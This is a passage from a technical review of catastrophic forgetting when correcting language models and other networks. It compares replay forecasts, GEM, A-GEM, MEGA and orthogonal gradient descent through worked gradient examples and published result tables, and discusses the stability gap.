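| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Frequency threshold | 4.65 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Trained logit forecast | 1.83 | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.52 |
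| Representation forecast | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Examples actually forgotten | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The last row is the ideal choice, which requires running the corrected model on all the retained examples after every correction. The representation forecast comes close to it on FLAN-T5 with thousands of times less computation, although training the forecaster first requires those full checks for many past corrections. The gap was larger for single corrections of BART0, where random replay cut the loss from 8.0% to 3.9%, the representation forecast cut it to 2.2%, and the ideal choice cut it to 0.4%. MEND, an editor trained in advance, lost slightly less than any form of replay on single corrections of FLAN-T5-large with LoRA, but fixed fewer errors (93.1% against 95.7%).

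Jin and Ren measured these losses on the same 3,600 examples from which they chose the replayed ones, which could overstate the method's benefit. They also tested FLAN-T5 on separate validation questions from the retained tasks. With LoRA, FLAN-T5-large scored 41.1% on these questions at the end of the sequence without replay, 42.8% with random replay and 44.8% with replay chosen by the representation forecast, so the protection extends beyond the stored examples.

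More random replay may achieve as much as better targeting. When Jin and Ren doubled the random replay for FLAN-T5-large with all weights trained, the loss over a sequence of corrections fell from 1.13% to 0.09%, below the 0.58% for targeted replay at the original amount. In the text, they equate three batches of targeted examples with six to fifteen batches of random ones, which does not match the printed figures. For single corrections, a tenfold increase in random replay raised the loss from 0.07% to 0.14%, probably because the model overfitted the replayed examples.

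The forecasts also get worse as corrections accumulate, because the forecaster learned from the original model. On a longer sequence with FLAN-T5-large, the F1 of the representation forecast fell from 40 after 10 corrections to 12 after 200. Keeping all the earlier predictions raised the F1 after 200 corrections to 23.

### What later studies changed

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found that gradients were poor predictors of which examples a model forgot. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model, separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents of the kind it was pretrained on. That rise had a correlation of only 0.06 with the rise predicted from the inner product of the task's and the document's gradients. Replacing the task's gradient with the actual change in the weights gave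 a correlation of −0.003, even though this inner product is the full first-order estimate of the rise over the whole run. Compressing the gradients to save storage may have added some noise, but correlations this low suggest that the gradients at the start of fine-tuning have little bearing on the damage after hundreds of steps.

Forgetting followed a simple pattern. Jin and Ren arranged the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document, and approximated each entry by multiplying a number for the task by a number for the document. One such product explained more than half of the variation in both OLMo-1B and the larger OLMo-7B, and a sum of three explained about 69% or more. In the single-product approximation, the same documents are always forgotten most, and the task determines only how much they are all forgotten. This fits how well the frequency threshold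 worked on FLAN-T5. On a smaller set of 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% of the variation for Pythia and MPT, two older model families, but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2.

They used this pattern to forecast forgetting. After training on a new task, they measured the damage on 30 examples and predicted the rest from the damage earlier tasks had done, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings. On an instruction-tuned OLMo model this reached an F1 of 58.2, against 55.5 for an adapted version of their earlier representation forecast and 6.4 for random guessing. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the two forecasts both scored about 43. In most set-ups, giving more replay to the examples with the greatest predicted damage reduced forgetting on held-out examples compared with random replay, but choosing examples by gradient inner product did not. The value of replay in general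 is less in doubt, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, kept the kernel but used it to explain how a model's answers change during training. (This is Yi Ren, not Jin's co-author Xiang Ren.) Their formula for the change in the log-probabilities on another example is

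Δ log p(x_r) ≈ −η A(x_r) K(x_r, x_c) e_c

The matrix A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. The term e_c shrinks as the model learns the new answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that expands on this work, reports that the kernel is steadier. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the ranking of which digits most affected one another stayed fairly stable for most of training.

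Ren also describes experiments with language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Rephrasings of a trained answer became more probable at first and then less. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers, but it also pushes down the alternatives because probabilities must sum to one. As the model becomes confident in the trained answer, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. A forecast based on the first step would therefore get the direction of the later changes wrong.

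The model also became steadily more likely to respond to one training question with the answer to another, and Ren suggests that this may explain one kind of hallucination. Checking whether the model still gives its earlier answers could miss this damage until the wrong answer becomes the most probable one.

The first-order approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the tangent kernel when a penalty keeps the weights near their pretrained values. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order approximation on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the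 most probable wrong one, which was 0.07 for the weight-loss question before the correction. For small weight changes, the predicted and measured changes in margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. But their five preregistered predictions of forgetting over whole runs all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest for which they had checked the approximation.

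Su and Zhang had more success with an upper limit on the probability that a run makes the model forget a given fact:

P(forgotten) ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero during a trial run, and R is an upper bound on the error that arises because the effect of a weight change on the margin shifts during training. V is the estimated variance of the margin due to the random order of the training data, and c is the most that a single step can move it. The proof covers only a linear approximation of the model, so they tested the limit on new training runs. It held in all 112 test conditions. A simpler version that set R to zero failed in 14 of them, always on facts for which R was at least as large as a. The full version gives no limit for such facts, so it offers little help with an answer as close to flipping as the one about losing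 weight.

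## Gradient Episodic Memory and its constraint for each past task

Jin and Ren protected at-risk answers by training on them again during each correction. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's earlier method, GEM (*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, 2017), instead uses the gradients on stored examples to determine which updates the network may make. They designed it for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, but the same calculation applies to a single correction.

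### From a limit on losses to a limit on gradients

The training data arrive as a stream of triplets (x, t, y), where x is an input, t is the number of the task it belongs to, and y is the right answer. One task's examples all arrive before the next task begins, and each passes through the stream only once. GEM has an episodic memory for each task, which holds the last examples to arrive from it. Write L_k for the average loss on the memory of task k. While the network learns task t, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato want to lower the loss on the current example subject to

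L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_old) for every earlier task k < t

θ_old stands for the parameters at the end of the previous task. The losses on earlier tasks may fall but not rise. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato decided against adding the stored examples to the training loss because they expected the network to overfit them. They also decided against holding the old outputs fixed because that would prevent the network from improving on earlier tasks.

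They call the effect of later learning on earlier tasks backward transfer, and measure it as

BWT = average over earlier tasks of (accuracy at the end − accuracy just after learning the task)

A negative value means forgetting. With only one earlier task, backward transfer is drawdown with the sign reversed.

Two simplifications make the requirement cheap to check. If no single step raises L_k, the loss can't end up higher than it began, so there is no need to keep the old network for comparison. And a small step −ηg changes L_k by about −η (g · g_k), where g is the gradient on the current example and g_k the gradient on the memory of task k. The requirement then becomes

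g · g_k ≥ 0 for every k < t

This rules out gradient conflict with each earlier task separately. If all the inner products pass, GEM takes the ordinary step. If any is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that passes:

minimise ½ ‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every k < t

### What projection costs the correction

In the earlier example, g_c = (−3, 4), g_r = (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. If the retained data counts as a single earlier task, the constraint requires the first entry of g̃ to be at least zero, and the closest such vector to (−3, 4) is (0, 4). The parameters then change by (0, −0.4) instead of (0.3, −0.4). The predicted rise in the retained loss goes from 0.3 to zero, and the predicted drop in the loss on the corrected example shrinks from 2.5 to 0.1 × 16 = 1.6.

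With one violated constraint, the solution is

g̃ = g_c − (g_c · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which subtracts the part of g_c that lies along g_r. Taking the inner product of both sides with g_c gives

g_c · g̃ = ‖g_c‖² (1 − cos²)

where cos is the cosine between the two gradients. A fraction 1 − cos² of the progress therefore survives. In the example this is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and 0.64 × 2.5 = 1.6. A cosine of −0.1 would leave 99% of the progress, a cosine of −0.9 would leave 19%, and directly opposed gradients would leave none.

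The length of g_r does not affect the result. If g_r shrinks to (0.01, 0), the projected gradient is still (0, 4), so projection reduces the correction's progress by 36% to avoid a rise of only 0.003 in the retained loss.

### One unknown for each earlier task

With several constraints, finding g̃ takes a small optimisation of its own. Stated directly, it has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, which was 1,109,240 in the larger network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used. They solve the dual problem instead, which has one unknown v_k for each earlier task. Let G be the table whose rows are the gradients g_k. The solution has the form

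g̃ = g + Gᵀ v

so v_k is the amount of g_k to add to the current gradient. The amounts come from

minimise ½ vᵀ G Gᵀ v + gᵀ Gᵀ v subject to v ≥ 0

If an earlier task's constraint holds as a strict inequality, its v_k is 0. In the example, the quantity to minimise is ½v² − 3v, which is lowest at v = 3. Adding 3 × (1, 0) to (−3, 4) gives (0, 4) again.

The 2017 paper has a stray minus sign in its definition of G. Taken literally, its formula would minimise ½v² + 3v, return v = 0 and leave the harmful gradient unchanged. Zhou and Li (2021) published a corrected derivation in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) note in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato fixed the sign online in September 2022. The released code, Facebook's *GradientEpisodicMemory*, has the correct signs.

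### When two constraints block a correction

If the retained data is divided into two tasks, one with the gradient (1, 0) as before and one with the gradient (0, −1), the first entry of g̃ may not be negative and the second may not be positive. The closest such vector to (−3, 4) is (0, 0), with v = (3, 4), so GEM makes no update. A step based on any other vector that satisfies both constraints, such as (1, −1), would raise the loss on the corrected example.

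This deadlock arises whenever −g_c is a sum of non-negative multiples of the retained gradients. Here, −g_c = (3, −4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, −1). This happens easily with two parameters. In a network with a million parameters and 19 earlier tasks, the retained gradients span at most 19 dimensions, so g_c is unlikely to lie entirely within their span. Losing only part of g_c is more likely, since each additional active constraint can remove more of it.

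### The margin γ

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report that adding a small constant γ to v made improvement on earlier tasks more likely, and they used γ = 0.5 in their main experiments. In the example, this value would raise v from 3 to 3.5 and give g̃ = (0.5, 4). The retained loss should then fall by 0.05, but progress on the correction would drop from 1.6 to 1.45.

Hess and colleagues found that the code instead makes γ the lowest value that any v_k may take, and applies this limit only when at least one constraint fails. In the example, the limit changes nothing because v is already 3. It affects earlier tasks that conflict mildly or not at all, because once any one task conflicts, the code adds at least half of every earlier task's gradient to the update. This is close to replay, so some of GEM's success on earlier tasks may come from training on the memories rather than from the projection.

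The best value of γ also depends on the data. Hess and colleagues applied GEM's projection to a training loss that already included replayed examples. On rotated digits, a larger γ improved the results. On a sequence of photograph tasks, the projection with γ = 0.5 cut final accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%. In follow-up runs, this large drop did not occur when γ was below 0.05.

### The results of 2017

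Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on three sequences of 20 tasks. Two used the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one, each task rotated the digits by a fixed angle, and in the other, each task shuffled the pixels in a fixed way. The third sequence divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 groups of five. For each sequence, the memories held a total of 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training images for the digit sequences and a tenth for CIFAR-100.

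The table gives the final accuracy on rotated digits, averaged over the tasks, with backward transfer in brackets. EWC is an earlier method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for previous tasks.

| Training method | One pass over each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, task by task | 0.53 (−0.08) | 0.43 (−0.40) |
| EWC | 0.55 (−0.19) | 0.61 (−0.11) |
| GEM | 0.86 (+0.05) | 0.89 (−0.02) |
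| Plain training, all tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Forgetting accounts for less than half of the 33-point gap between GEM and plain training after one pass. Subtracting backward transfer from final accuracy shows that plain training had an accuracy of about 0.61 on a task it had just learned, compared with 0.81 for GEM. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose each method's learning rate by its results, using 0.003 for plain training and 0.1 for GEM. Plain training probably did best at a rate low enough to limit forgetting, and so learned each task poorly.

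Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat the run on shuffled data as an upper bound, yet GEM outperformed it after one pass. The shuffled network saw each image once, whereas GEM computed gradients on its stored images at every step and could reuse them many times. After five passes, the two performed equally well.

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of Gradient Episodic Memory rose with the size of the memory, from 0.487 with 200 stored photographs (ten per task) to 0.579 with 1,280, 0.633 with 2,560 and 0.654 with 5,120. The accuracy of iCaRL, which also stores examples, rose from 0.436 to 0.508 over the same range of memory sizes.

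Three reviewers for NIPS 2017 criticized the submitted version of *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. One suspected that the comparison with iCaRL was unfair, because iCaRL normally chooses among all 100 classes while GEM chose among the five in a stated task. In the released code, iCaRL is also given the task, which largely answers this objection. Two reviewers asked how well a network would do without the restrictions of the stream. The published paper includes a run on shuffled data, but only for rotated digits. The submission was also criticized for presenting established ideas as new, including the labelling of examples by task and the term "continuum learning". The published version uses the standard term, "continual learning".

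A reviewer also asked about running time. On rotated digits, GEM took 135 seconds against 11 for plain training and 169 for EWC.

### Small steps

The inner-product test is reliable only if the retained loss is nearly linear over the length of a step. Suppose the retained loss in the two-parameter example starts at a minimum, with zero slope and a curvature of 1 along the first parameter. The gradients do not conflict yet, so GEM permits the full step of (0.3, −0.4), and the retained loss rises by ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. The retained gradient is now (0.3, 0), which does conflict with g_c. GEM projects the next step to prevent further movement along the first parameter, but the constraint does not require the network to undo the earlier movement. With steps a tenth as long, GEM would have detected the conflict after a rise of only 0.00045.

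This damage would have violated the original requirement, which compares the loss with its value at the end of the previous task. The gradient test compares each step only with the one before, so small rises in the loss can add up without violating it.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found a pattern like this by testing networks after every update rather than only at the end of each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply just after the network switched to a new one, then partly recovered, which they call the stability gap. GEM had a larger gap than replay, although they had thought it might avoid the gap because the sign of an inner product does not depend on the retained gradient's length. *SLE-FNO*, a 2026 paper on networks for physical simulation, still describes GEM as "stronger protection against forgetting than standard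 replay", which these measurements contradict.

Hess and colleagues' full results show how much the gap depends on step size. They trained networks to classify digits at three rotations, one rotation after another. The table gives the lowest accuracy on each earlier task after the network learned it, averaged over those tasks, and the final accuracy on all three tasks.

| Learning rate | Plain training, lowest | Plain training, final | GEM, lowest | GEM, final |
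|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.9% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 30.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.001 | 31.2% | 53.2% | 84.6% | 90.8% |

Smaller steps did little for plain training, which moves about the same total distance at any step size. They helped GEM a great deal, because it checks for conflict again after each step. At the lowest learning rate, GEM's lowest accuracy matched replay's (84.9%). Final accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed these effects.

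The stability gap also occurs with methods other than GEM and with larger memories. Hess and colleagues observed it in networks that trained on all the old data alongside the new, and *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it in networks that learn by trial and error.

### Representative memories and fresh gradients

GEM protects the loss on the stored examples, and on other earlier data only to the extent that the data resembles them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a simple rule, keeping the last examples of each task, and did not try to improve it. The gain from 0.487 to 0.654 on CIFAR-100 suggests that ten photographs represent a task of five classes badly. But a larger memory does not help with cancellation, because each g_k is still an average.

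The constraints also need up-to-date gradients of the old losses, because every step changes them. The released code recomputes each g_k from the whole memory of its task at every step. By the twentieth task, it computes gradients on about 4,900 stored examples for each batch of ten new ones. Hess and colleagues used small samples from each memory instead, but adding GEM's projection to replay still raised training time from 59 to 252 seconds. A-GEM, a 2018 successor, reduces the computation by replacing the separate constraints with a single constraint on the average loss over the stored examples.

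### Changing the strictness of the constraint

Several later methods keep the projection but alter what it demands. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, start from the averaged version, scale both gradients to length 1 and require

g̃ · g_r ≥ ε

with ε between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a positive ε is a stricter demand than GEM's, because the retained loss has to fall. What becomes adjustable is the balance between old and new. In the running example, the scaled correction gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and ε = 0.5 gives g̃ = (0.5, 0.8). Progress on the correction is then about half of what it would be with ε = 0. If the cosine were −0.8 instead of −0.6, the same ε would produce a step that raises the loss on the corrected example.

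Hu and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.07 for digits with shuffled pixels and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. With suitable values, their method was more accurate than A-GEM on both. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) also treats GEM's γ as a way to tighten the constraint, and proposes finer-grained constraints in its place.

The stored examples can also contribute to the update before projection. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) adds a replay loss to the loss on new data and projects the combined gradient only if it conflicts with the gradient on the stored examples.

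### When the new task is one corrected example

When correcting a single error, we can treat all the retained data as one task with one constraint. This requires one extra gradient per step and cannot produce the two-constraint deadlock, but it protects only the average loss. For the two retained examples with gradients (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the average gradient is zero, so the constraint allows the full correction step, which made the network get one of them wrong. If each example has its own constraint, the first entry of g̃ must be zero, and the projected gradient (0, 4) leaves both losses unchanged to first order.

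Dividing the retained data more finely therefore gives better protection but makes deadlock more likely. Deadlock is more serious for a correction than for a new task, because a task supplies a different batch at each step, and the next batch may have a gradient that the constraints permit. A correction uses the same example at every step, so if the projected gradient is zero, the parameters and all the gradients stay the same. The correction then never finishes unless someone relaxes a constraint or changes the stored sample.

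A trained network's retained gradient is also likely to be short, and projecting against it can then slow progress considerably for little benefit. The released code adds 0.001 to the diagonal of G Gᵀ, apparently to keep the calculation stable, and this also weakens the projection when the gradient is short. With g_r = (0.01, 0), the addition is ten times the gradient's squared length, and the projection removes only 9% of the conflict.

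GEM's final accuracies are a poor guide to the drawdown from one correction, because a correction may end before accuracy on earlier tasks recovers. Hess and colleagues trained on each set of rotated digits for 2,000 steps, which left plenty of time for that recovery, but Sinitsin and colleagues' corrections took about three and a half steps. An engineer who stops as soon as the answer changes may therefore leave the network at the bottom of the stability gap. Taking smaller steps would apply the constraint more often, but would also require computing the retained gradient more often.

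## A-GEM's averaged constraint, compared with replay

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced GEM's constraints with a single constraint on the average loss over all the stored examples. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each earlier task at every step.

### One constraint on the average loss

At each step, A-GEM (averaged GEM) draws a random batch from the combined memory of all earlier tasks and computes one gradient on it, which serves as g_r. If this conflicts with the new gradient g, A-GEM applies GEM's projection for a single constraint:

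g̃ = g − (g · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

A-GEM therefore never has to solve an optimisation problem.

When the retained gradients were (1, 0) and (0, −1), GEM could make no update at all for g_c = (−3, 4). The average of the two is (0.5, −0.5). Its inner product with g_c is −3.5 and its squared length is 0.5, so A-GEM adds seven times the average to g_c:

g̃ = (−3, 4) + 7 × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on the corrected example falls by 0.05, compared with 2.5 for an unprotected step. The first retained loss also falls by 0.05, and the second rises by 0.05.

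Averaging breaks the deadlock, but it can concentrate the damage on one earlier task. If the slopes stayed the same, A-GEM would need 50 of these steps to match the progress of one unprotected step. Those 50 steps would raise the second retained loss by 2.5, compared with 0.4 for the unprotected step. The slopes in a real network would change long before that, but the constraint doesn't limit how much the loss on one earlier task can rise while the losses on others fall.

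### Accuracy and running time against GEM

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 20 tasks, including digits with shuffled pixels and CIFAR-100 photographs in groups of five classes. They used three tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, then made a single training pass through the other 17. In the table, forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best accuracy on each earlier task.

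| Method | Digits: accuracy | Forgetting | Time | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Forgetting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.9% | 51 | 186 s | 42.9% | 25 | 105 s |
| EWC | 68.3% | 29 | 403 s | 42.4% | 26 | 250 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 6 | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 6 | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 6 | 477 s | 62.3% | 7 | 449 s |

In the paper's own timings, A-GEM is 7 times faster than GEM on the digits and 12 times faster on the photographs, although the paper describes it as about 100 times faster. On CIFAR-100 the batch was large enough to hold the entire memory, so A-GEM saved time there by computing one gradient instead of up to 16, not by sampling the memory.

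Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a low-compute alternative that checks one randomly chosen earlier task at each step. It reached only 56.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 12 points of forgetting.

Averaging should protect individual tasks less well, and on the stored photographs it did. The worst-hit task lost 15 points with A-GEM and 5 with GEM. But on test photographs from the same tasks, the worst loss was 15 points with A-GEM and 14 with GEM. GEM's stricter constraints mostly protected the stored examples, so they are useful for a correction only if the stored examples are the answers that matter.

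### Constraint or training data

Hess and colleagues argue that GEM and A-GEM under-use their memories. The stored examples restrict which updates the network may make, but the network still minimises only the loss on the new task. Replay minimises an approximation to the joint loss on the new and old data. Hess and colleagues cite later studies in which the overfitting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato feared did less harm than expected.

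The difference matters most after a correction has succeeded. In the earlier example where the retained loss started at a minimum, the first correction step moved the first parameter by 0.3, and projection did not undo this. Once the network has learned the corrected answer, g_c is close to zero, so A-GEM's update is too, and the damage remains. With replay, the update still includes the retained gradient (0.3, 0), which moves the parameter back towards the minimum.

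In Hess and colleagues' experiment with three rotations of the digits, A-GEM had a final accuracy of 65.2% at the highest learning rate, compared with 91.9% for replay and 91.8% for GEM. The near-tie between GEM and A-GEM in the 2018 results therefore does not hold in every experiment. GEM's margin γ, which A-GEM lacks, may explain much of the difference.

### Weighted mixtures of the two gradients

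Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, write projection and replay as two cases of the same update:

g̃ = α₁ g + α₂ g_r

Replay with equal weights sets both α₁ and α₂ to 1. A-GEM also keeps α₁ at 1, but sets α₂ to −(g · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² when the gradients conflict and to 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues object that the new task always has the same weight, however well the network has already learned it. Their first method, MEGA-I, takes the weights from the current losses:

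α₁ = 1 and α₂ = L_r / L_new, while L_new > ε

α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, once L_new ≤ ε

Here L_new is the loss on the new data and ε is a small threshold. When L_new is below ε, the network trains only on stored examples. MEGA-II scales both gradients to length 1, multiplies each by its loss, adds them, and rescales the sum to the length of the new gradient.

The table gives the final accuracy in per cent on the two earlier sequences and on two sequences of bird and animal photographs.

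| Update | Digits | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 89.3 | 61.3 | 61.8 | 45.0 |
| Equal weights | 90.7 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 53.6 |
| MEGA-I | 91.1 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 54.8 |
| MEGA-II | 91.2 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 54.3 |

These results support Hess and colleagues' argument. Simply adding the two gradients beat A-GEM on all four sequences, and on the birds it won by 17.6 points, compared with 17.9 for MEGA-I. MEGA-I's changing weights added less than 1.5 points to any result, and the gain exceeded the variation between runs only on the digits.

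Weighting by loss would do little to protect the retained data at the start of a correction. Suppose g_c = (−3, 4) and g_r = (1, 0), with a loss of 3.9 on the corrected example and 0.1 on the retained data. MEGA-I gives the retained gradient a weight of 0.1/3.9, or about 0.026, so the update is (−2.97, 4). By the first-order estimate, the retained loss rises by 0.297, compared with 0.3 without protection. Equal weights would reduce the rise to 0.2, and A-GEM would reduce it to zero. In MEGA-I, the retained gradient's weight grows only as the loss on the corrected example falls or the loss on the retained data rises.

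### The stability gap

Replay with fixed weights also gives the stored examples little influence at first, which leads to the stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs, five at a time. Its final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 32.9%. But when the network was tested after every update, the lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier task after learning it averaged only 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 updates gave 3.6% because it missed the lowest points.

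The stability gap widened when successive tasks differed more. De Lange and colleagues rotated the digits by a further 10 degrees for each new task in one sequence and by 80 degrees in another. The larger rotation lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points, but it lowered the average lowest accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain the gap by dividing the replay update into two parts:

g̃ = α g_new + (1 − α) g_old

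When training on a new task begins, the network has just converged on the old data, so g_old is close to zero and g_new dominates the first updates. These updates damage the old answers, which makes g_old larger, and the network then relearns the old data. De Lange and colleagues confirmed that the replay gradient was nearly zero at the start of each new digit task. Replay therefore preserves old knowledge partly by repairing damage. EWC's penalty also gives little protection at first, because it is zero until the weights move.

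A single correction starts similarly, with a large g_c and a small retained gradient, so continuing replay after the answer has changed can repair some of the damage.

Storing all the old data does not eliminate the stability gap. Hess and colleagues cite *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (Kamath and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the gap occurs even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* identifies the gap as a major obstacle to updating large pretrained networks without retraining them from scratch.

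The collapse may still be avoidable, because there is often a path through parameter space along which the loss on old data stays low. Hess and colleagues point to earlier work that found such a path in the straight line between the old solution and one reached by training on old and new data together. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for two of four algorithms that learned to balance a pole. Performance on the first task held up along the straight line between the networks saved before and after new training, although it had dropped sharply during that training. For the other two algorithms, it dropped along the line as well.

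De Lange and colleagues did not determine why GEM's projection does not find such a route. Part of the reason may be that a small batch gives an unreliable estimate of the direction near a minimum. Momentum could also contribute, because it carries part of each step into the next. Hess and colleagues applied it after projection, so a step could include movement that the current constraint would have removed.

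### Adding the constraint to replay

Hess and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches by minimising the joint loss and projecting its gradient whenever it conflicted with the gradient on the old data. They preregistered the experiments and expected the combination to shrink the stability gap and perhaps improve the final result. Each cell in the table gives the average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks, then the final accuracy on all tasks, in per cent.

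| Task sequence | Replay | Replay + A-GEM | Replay + GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 83.1 / 91.9 | 82.5 / 91.8 | 84.1 / 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, same 20 categories in every task | 33.2 / 48.6 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 7.2 / 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ten new classes per task | 12.4 / 22.8 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 7.1 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five new classes per task | 8.6 / 16.9 | 8.3 / 16.9 | 0.0 / 4.7 |

A-GEM's projection made no significant difference on any of the four sequences and did not consistently help two more advanced replay methods. It raised training time only slightly, from 59.2 to 61.5 seconds, because replay already computes both gradients. GEM's projection helped on the digits but did severe damage on the photographs, where γ was probably too large.

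The algebra suggests why A-GEM adds so little. For the nth task, Hess and colleagues give the new data a weight of 1/n and the old data the rest, so the replay gradient conflicts with g_old only if

g_new · g_old < −(n − 1) ‖g_old‖²

The old gradient in the replay update usually offsets the conflict by itself. The projection takes effect only when g_old is short compared with g_new, as it is just after a new task begins, and that is when the direction of g_old is least reliable. In single-pass runs on the CIFAR-100 sequence with fixed categories, A-GEM's projection never took effect.

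Other methods have since reduced the gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) describes one that did so both with full access to old data and with replay, but did not improve final performance. *STABLE* (2026) presents an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly after a change of task. It substantially improved retention when it replaced the standard optimiser, Adam, in methods with no protection against forgetting. Replay probably repairs much of the early damage, so preventing that damage matters more for the final result when there is no replay.

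### A comparison over three updates

*SLE-FNO* compares GEM with replay on a network that predicts the stress of flowing blood on an artery wall. The network first learned from 160 simulations and then had three updates, each with eight simulations of unfamiliar vessel shapes and flow rates. The replay memory held 16 of the original simulations and, later, one from each earlier update. The table gives the average accuracy on everything learned so far, where 1 is a perfect prediction, with the average forgetting in brackets.

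| Method | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.787 (0.322) | 0.718 (0.268) | 0.473 (0.542) |
| GEM | 0.893 (0.069) | 0.768 (0.156) | 0.630 (0.314) |
| Replay, random examples | 0.903 (0.086) | 0.814 (0.106) | 0.813 (0.086) |

After one update, GEM had forgotten slightly less than replay but had learned the new simulations less well (0.871 against 0.907). Its disadvantage grew with each further update. By the end, its accuracy on the first set of new simulations had fallen to 0.500, compared with 0.830 for replay. This suggests that a gradient constraint can work about as well as replay for one update but may be a poor choice for sequential editing.

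LoRA showed no forgetting and finished with an average accuracy of 0.875, because it left the original weights unchanged and trained a separate set of added weights for each update. In that comparison, however, the network was given the correct set of added weights for each input.

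## Storing protected directions instead of examples

Replay, GEM and A-GEM keep examples from the retained data and compute new gradients on them throughout training. Other methods calculate only once, when the old training ends, which parameter changes would disturb the old answers. They store those directions and keep later updates orthogonal (perpendicular) to them. An engineer can then delete the examples, which is useful when they are private.

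### Gradients of the outputs

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) store gradients of a classifier's logits. A parameter change Δ alters the logit z_k(x) by about ∇z_k(x) · Δ, so a change orthogonal to this gradient leaves the logit unchanged to first order.

Gradients of the loss are less informative in a trained network. As in the kernel calculation for FLAN-T5, the loss gradient on an example is J(x)ᵀ e, where J(x) holds the logit gradients and e the errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the right one a probability of 99%. Then e is (−0.01, 0.01), and the loss gradient is only a hundredth as long as the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A better fit shrinks the loss gradient further, but a training step can still change the answer. A few badly fitted examples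 can also dominate the average gradient that GEM uses, even when most examples are fitted well.

The logit gradients also account for most of the curvature. For a well-fitted example, the Hessian H of the loss is approximately J(x)ᵀ S J(x), where S depends only on the predicted probabilities. If J(x)Δ is zero, ΔᵀHΔ is therefore approximately zero too. In the earlier example where the retained loss started at a minimum, GEM allowed the full first step because the retained gradient was zero. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) would have blocked the harmful part of that step.

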